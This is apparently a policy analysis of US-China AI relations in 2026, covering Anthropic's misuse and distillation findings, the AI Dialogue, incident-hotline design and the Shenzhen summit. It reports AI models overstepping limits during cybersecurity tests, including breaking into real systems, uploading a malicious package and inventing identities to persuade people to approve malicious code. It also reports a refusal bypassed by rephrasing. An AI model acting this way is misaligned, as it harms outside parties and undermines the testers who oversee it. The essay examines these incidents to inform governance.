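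Anthropic also made new accusations about distillation, the subject of its June complaint about Alibaba. A Reuters report carried by the American radio station WDEZ says Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day. That is roughly 850 per account, far more than the 26 or so implied by the June figures, and much harder to mistake for ordinary programming.

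Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed live conversations with their own customers, some containing sensitive information, to Claude and trained on its answers. If this is true, both companies were sending their customers' private data to Anthropic, which Beijing accused of collecting too much of it.

None of the hacking, weapons or surveillance cases involved Mythos or Fable, but one distillation case involved a model of that class. It may be the same case the White House raised in July, when it accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5.

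The findings support Anthropic's reasons for excluding China but also show that the exclusion works poorly. Claude's refusals were unreliable too. In one surveillance case, it declined to write a report, then gave usable advice on suppressing dissent when the user rephrased the request. All the evidence comes from accounts that only Anthropic can inspect, and several attributions are tentative.

The document could also confirm Chinese officials' own fears. Anthropic had read the working files of people it linked to Chinese police and state security, and said it shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate. This was a limited version of the data sharing Wu Xinbo had worried about in August, as it involved users who had broken Anthropic's rules.

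Martin notes that Beijing routinely denies conducting cyber operations, and Chen did not discuss China's own use of AI for hacking. The foreign ministry rebuked Amodei on September 14 over his essay, not these findings.

### How Chinese AI workers came to see Anthropic

In April, many Chinese programmers admired Anthropic's products but resented its politics. By September, some of them saw the company as an enemy. Zhang's September 18 article for ChinaTalk begins with the blog post by Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who wants advanced AI supplied openly and cheaply to everyone. Liu published the post on September 13, the same day as Chen's article, after DeepSeek released its V4.1-Flash model.

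Liu wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but suspects Liu considers it a fair reply to Amodei's accusations against the Chinese system. Liu was also unhappy about his own side of the race, but saw no point in slowing down because other companies would build the same models anyway.

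Zhang attributes the anger to disappointment. Chinese AI researchers grew up in an international field and believed they shared ideals and business sense with their American counterparts. They are now discovering that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War. At a machine learning conference in Seoul that summer, Zhang explained to a Chinese attendee Amodei's view that democracies must lead in AI because it will multiply national power, and so should deny China advanced chips. The attendee could hardly believe the reasoning was so simple.

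According to Zhang, political analysts in Beijing make a related mistake. They look for a coordinated plot against China and search balance sheets and polls for its motives, so they underestimate how sincerely Americans hold these beliefs. Yuyuantantian only partly fits this description, because it treated Anthropic's lobbying and planned share sale as a bid for power but also accepted that Amodei meant what he said, and found his sincerity more frightening.

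Liu speaks for himself, and it is hard to tell how many of his colleagues agree. DeepSeek neither endorsed his post nor asked him to remove it. Comments on Chinese technology forums were overwhelmingly supportive, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist", but people who disagreed had little reason to join in. Censorship also shapes what appears online, and Liu broke off a passage about communism because he worried that censors would block it. State-owned Yicai and other outlets covered him sympathetically, which suggests that the authorities tolerated his view but doesn't show that they had asked for it.

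Some commenters dismissed Amodei's warnings about AI as alarmism while their government was writing loss of control into its safety framework. Chen and Liu objected to Anthropic for different reasons. Chen feared what its models could do to Chinese networks.

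## The Washington summit and the Shenzhen follow-up

On September 20, four days before Xi's meeting with Trump, the two governments' economic teams met in New York. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side with Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report in China Daily, covers AI in only one sentence, which gives no topics or results.

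The American account was a little more specific. Bessent pressed for a hotline between the two governments for AI incidents at the weekend's meetings, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Analysts had suggested one before the May summit. All three officials deal in trade and finance, so they could agree that a hotline should exist but were not well suited to work out how it should operate.

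### What the leaders said in Washington

Xi visited the United States from September 23 to 25. When he met Trump on the 24th, he proposed that the two countries keep discussing AI and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI," according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an International Business Times story. In May, Bessent had talked about keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Xi's phrase is broader, since a country would also consider it malicious if another government used Mythos to break into its networks. But Xi named no country or model, and he may have meant only criminals.

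The summit came after weeks of public argument about the dangers of AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had quit Anthropic and accused it and its rivals of gambling with people's lives. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk then called for stricter regulation of frontier models. Trump dismissed the fears as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China win the AI race, while Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States win it, so each side had a reason to reject limits.

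By the time Trump and Xi met, the Chinese side had softened more than Trump had. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as Reuters later recalled in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

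The Associated Press judged that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two leaders extended their trade truce by two months and kept working towards lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Chinese negotiators had wanted an extension of one or two years, according to *Gung-Ho Diplomacy* (Farquharson, 2026), a survey of Chinese commentary. Because the leaders had so little else to announce, the AI agreement became one of the more notable results.

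### Two texts on one agreement

The White House published its three-sentence version late on Friday, September 25, in a fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own version, also three sentences long, on Saturday as the seventh of eight points in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

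| Point | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Direct line | A channel "for SI incidents" | A channel "for AI incidents" |

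Trump dislikes the term "AI" and prefers "super intelligence". The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to use the new name, Berkowitz reports. If so, Beijing ignored the agreement within a day. Its text uses only "AI", and Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke on September 28 of an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

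The difference is probably harmless, because American officials use the two terms for the same technology. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, so if anyone took the White House's wording literally, a channel for superintelligence incidents would not cover an accident with Mythos.

The dates also differ slightly, since "by November" would allow an earlier session and "in November" would not. Both governments called the November session the "next" exchange, which suggests they counted the New York talks as the first, but The Express Tribune described the November session as the first.

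Neither the Chinese text nor the White House's three sentences on the dialogue mention Mythos, Anthropic, Chinese access to American models, or the use of AI to attack another country's networks. Neither text mentions the two conditions that Yuyuantantian had set in August for talks: a jointly drawn line between security and competition, and outside audits of American companies.

Officials may still have raised these matters in private. Ren Yi, a well-connected Chinese political blogger whom Farquharson translates, thinks the two sides deliberately left the hardest subjects for later, and quotes the saying "Don't point to the pot that isn't boiling." He was writing about the summit in general, but his explanation fits Mythos well, since neither government could settle Beijing's complaints in a three-day visit and a public quarrel over them would have spoiled the visit.

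Both governments also adopted language about a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". When the Trump administration talks about fairness and reciprocity, it usually means trade balances and market access. After the summit, Yuyuantantian interpreted respect as covering each country's political system and path of development, and reciprocity as including equal standing in international affairs. A Chinese negotiator could use this reading to argue that Anthropic should not exclude a whole country. An American could reply that the language is about trade. Less than a month after calling Anthropic a "monster", the account approvingly quoted Trump's use of "gung-ho", which came into English from the name of China's wartime industrial cooperatives.

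Guo welcomed the dialogue but repeated that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. That protects China against the objection some of its own analysts made in the spring, that a two-country arrangement would undercut its support for the UN.

### How an incident channel could work

Suppose a Chinese power company finds an AI agent inside its network and traces it to servers in the United States. Beijing has to decide whether the agent is part of an American intelligence operation, is being run by a criminal with a stolen account, or has escaped from a laboratory test. The American lab may already know the answer. If the lab tells Washington and Washington tells Beijing within hours, China can block the agent and has less reason to retaliate. This works only if the lab reports promptly, Washington passes the message on truthfully, and Beijing believes it.

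Karson and Koh set out the most detailed public design for an incident channel in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, and wrote after the May summit, when the governments had agreed to hold talks on AI but had not yet set up a channel. They define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and demands an urgent, large-scale response, so a model's gradual deterioration would not qualify.

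They would have civilians run the line. The State Department could run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests frontier models before release under agreements with the leading labs. The department already runs the American end of a similar arrangement for nuclear risks. In China, the Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI and has the technical staff the ministry lacks. These pairings would give the diplomats someone who can judge whether an alarming log file matters. The Treasury might also want the job, since Bessent led the September talks, but it would need to bring in technical experts from elsewhere.

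Under this plan, messages would be voluntary and factual. The two sides would use the line regularly for minor business so that their staff would know each other and the procedure before an emergency. They would agree on a standard form, perhaps based on one of several existing schemes for classifying AI accidents. They would not use the line to assign blame or exchange intelligence.

A voluntary channel is easier to agree on, and it gives neither government much to bargain with. Karson and Koh worry that China might demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They think the best protection is for each side to see the channel as useful to itself. Either government can stay silent about an incident that embarrasses it, which is a real weakness. But a binding duty to report would also be hard to enforce, because the other side would often have no way of knowing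 that an incident had happened.

The channel's scope is the bigger limitation in addressing Beijing's fear of Mythos. Karson and Koh exclude clearly hostile acts that one side attributes to a state. They are right to do so, since no intelligence agency would announce its own operation over a hotline. Even a well-designed channel therefore wouldn't protect China from the NSA. It could only make Chinese officials less likely to mistake an accident for the NSA's work.

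The September texts did not settle how the line would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents were serious enough to report, or what either government should do after an alert. Bessent said only that each side should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that without shared criteria one government might still misread a technical failure as an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the two sides could start by exchanging non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust might delay even this.

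### What a threshold would have to decide

Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July 30 and September 9 offer a good test of any threshold. In them, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository from which programmers download ready-made code. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

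Other developers had similar accidents. Google and Meta confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. OpenAI disclosed that in June one of its models had reached non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics, though the company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. In a separate British government test, an Anthropic model invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code.

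Under Karson and Koh's definition, Washington probably should not have called Beijing about any of these incidents. The models broke into systems that did not belong to the testers, which is serious, but nothing in these accounts suggests a danger to life or property that needed an urgent, large-scale response.

The Mythos 5 package is the hardest case. People anywhere can download code from a public repository, so the package could in principle have reached a Chinese company. If it had, Chinese investigators would have found malicious code written by the model their government feared most, and they would have had little reason to assume an accident. A threshold based only on damage would exclude such a case until someone was harmed.

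A very low threshold would also have problems. If each government had to report every time a model entered a real system without permission, Washington would have made several calls in one summer. This would keep the line in use, as Karson and Koh want, but each call would also reveal to a rival something about what American models can do and how their developers lose control of them. Chinese labs would have to accept the same exposure. Beijing would also have to learn about the accidents before it could report them, and Karson and Koh consider incident reporting underdeveloped in both countries.

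A better criterion might be whether the other government could mistake the incident for a deliberate attack. It would cover the Mythos 5 package if there were any sign that the code had reached China, but not an accident that stayed within a consenting company's network. Officials would still have to use judgement, but about the risk that the channel exists to reduce.

The governments would also have to decide when the time limit for a warning begins. A developer usually knows about an accident before its government does, and it may need days to establish what happened. In the June settlement over Fable 5, Anthropic promised Washington faster warnings about misuse, but a test that goes wrong is not ordinarily considered misuse. If a government must wait for the company's complete account, its warning may arrive after the victim has drawn its own conclusions. A brief early message, such as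 "this may be ours, and we are looking into it", would be more useful.

Another question is what an alert would oblige each side to do. The sender could promise to stop the model and share enough technical detail for the victim to find and remove it. The receiver could promise to acknowledge the message and hold off on retaliation while both sides investigate. But details that help a victim clean its network might also reveal how the model got in, and a government that had agreed to wait would be vulnerable if the "accident" turned out to be an attack.

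### Hotlines that nobody answered

China and the United States have had emergency lines for decades, but the lines have a poor record. American officials called Beijing on the leaders' hotline after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. According to Karson and Koh, nobody answered either time. A separate line between the two defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice for a call, which is too slow for responding to an AI agent spreading through a network. China left that line unused when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and again during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

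In all four cases, the equipment was available but politics prevented communication. Chinese leaders may have wanted time to agree on a position, or they may have used silence to show their anger. An AI incident could easily cause the same reaction, especially if it involved Anthropic. So the most important design choice may be to let technical staff answer messages without first asking the leadership. Karson and Koh favour the Cyberspace Administration partly for this reason, and prefer civilian agencies because governments tend to cut military contacts first when they quarrel.

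In 1999 and 2001, Chinese servicemen or civilians had died and the public demanded a response. A warning about a runaway model might come before any harm, when Beijing would have little to lose by answering, so there is some ground for hope. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment had low expectations in the spring of any line for such warnings, and the September agreement gave little reason to raise them.

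The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The Chinese text lists the memorandum separately from the AI channel. Somebody will need to decide which channel to use if an AI system causes a military incident.

### Bessent's aims and the chip rule

On November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology," The Straits Times reports. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems," and said that Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the talks. He warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

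This programme was narrower and more technical than the one Bessent had described at the end of September, when he also mentioned protocols for uncontrollable AI agents and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Comparing test methods is a sensible start, because neither side has to give up anything it needs to compete. It would also help the two governments agree on a threshold for serious incidents, since they will disagree about which incidents qualify if they measure dangerous abilities differently. But EconoTimes notes that China's public summary listed none of Bessent's specific topics, so he was describing the American agenda.

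China's statements stayed general. On November 16, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called for international cooperation on AI governance, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026).

That same Monday, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best American chips, but they could rent time on them in data centres abroad. The new rule requires companies to have a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met.

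The rule could matter more to China's position than anything in the AI Dialogue. The Business Times cited unnamed sources saying Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. China's most practical response to being excluded from Mythos was to build equally good models, and the rule makes that slower and more expensive.

The timing may reflect a divided administration more than a plan. Bessent had earlier acknowledged differences between his department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's over chip restrictions. After the trip, he played them down and said officials were all committed to following Trump's instructions. Either way, Beijing saw one department offer talks on shared risks while another restricted the computing power that Chinese labs needed.

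### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19, alongside the APEC leaders' summit. Their third meeting of the year was a warm one. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi had greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump talked about trade, farmers, Iran and the Strait of Hormuz in his opening remarks, while Xi spoke about managing differences.

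George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the business summit, told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something simple. Starting that way would be a reasonable way to build trust, but it also meant the leaders could have a friendly meeting without discussing Mythos.

The main AI result came out the next day, when Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He called it one of the major achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in several ways:

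- humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions"
- neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved

The first version is much broader than the other two. It would cover a drone that picks its own target or an automated system that blocks an intrusion. The others would leave both countries free to automate everything short of a major operation, and "major" would need a definition. All three go further than the statement Biden and Xi made in Lima in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

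Bessent's interview is weak evidence for an agreement between two nuclear powers. Reuters reported no joint text and no confirmation from Beijing. The protocol that Bessent had announced on CNBC in May was also missing from China's account. Trump and Xi probably did discuss human control, since Xi had raised it in September and either could endorse it without giving up much. It is much less certain that they agreed on a binding rule.

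The principle is also close to the limit on lethal autonomous warfare that Anthropic had refused to drop for the Pentagon. The leaders' version, as Bessent described it, includes no enforcement mechanism.

### Did the AI Dialogue meet?

Both governments had promised an exchange by the end of November, but as of November 17 they had not announced a date. It is unclear whether the exchange took place.

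Shenzhen was the obvious occasion for a first session of the dialogue, since Bessent and many Chinese officials were there and he had said that the leaders' meeting would advance it. But the presidents' hour-long meeting, which also had to cover Iran and soybeans, was no substitute for experts discussing how to test models. In Reuters' account of the CNBC interview, Bessent credited Trump and Xi themselves with the military agreement and didn't mention a session of the dialogue, a Chinese counterpart or any progress on the incident channel. He had promoted both the dialogue and the channel, so he had good reason to mention a successful first session. His silence makes one less likely, though officials could have met quietly or by video. The new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on November 13, and China's Commerce Ministry confirmed it only six days later.

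There is therefore no known list of participants, which matters because Melanie Hart of the Atlantic Council had proposed in the spring that Washington judge Beijing's seriousness by whether it sent technical experts. There is also no sign that the incident channel was working by early December. If a model from either country had broken into the other's systems that week, officials would probably have used embassies and the old hotlines instead.

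### Beijing's two complaints in early December

Bloomberg had reported two complaints in August, one about offensive use and one about access.

Neither the September texts nor Bessent's account of Shenzhen included any change to China's access to Mythos. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 in November, but its rules still excluded China, and no government agreement had overridden them. Washington was also unlikely to encourage the company to relax those rules. In early December Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of the annual defence bill, and few members would have wanted to defend giving China a stronger hacking model than it could build itself.

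Chinese labs had done more than diplomats to address the complaint. Since early November, Chinese organisations had been able to search their own software for flaws without Anthropic's permission, using Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was roughly as skilled as Mythos 5. They still lacked access to Mythos 5.2, and the November chip rule could make it harder for Moonshot to keep up.

The reported agreement on military decisions is the only one that might limit offensive use, and it would barely affect Mythos. An American officer who orders a break-in and uses the model to find a way in would satisfy the agreement's requirement for a human. Most hacking for espionage is also not a "major military operation". The agreement would matter for a system that chose and attacked Chinese networks entirely on its own, but the reports about the NSA describe people using Mythos as a tool.

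In the same interview, Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. By November, a senior official in Washington was publicly describing Chinese models much as unnamed officials in Beijing had reportedly described Mythos.

China has publicly criticized Anthropic but does not appear to have taken any formal measure against the company, such as a listing or a ban. That is consistent with what Bloomberg's sources said about Beijing's plans in August. One would also expect restraint from a government whose trade truce is due to expire on January 10 and which plans to meet Trump again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
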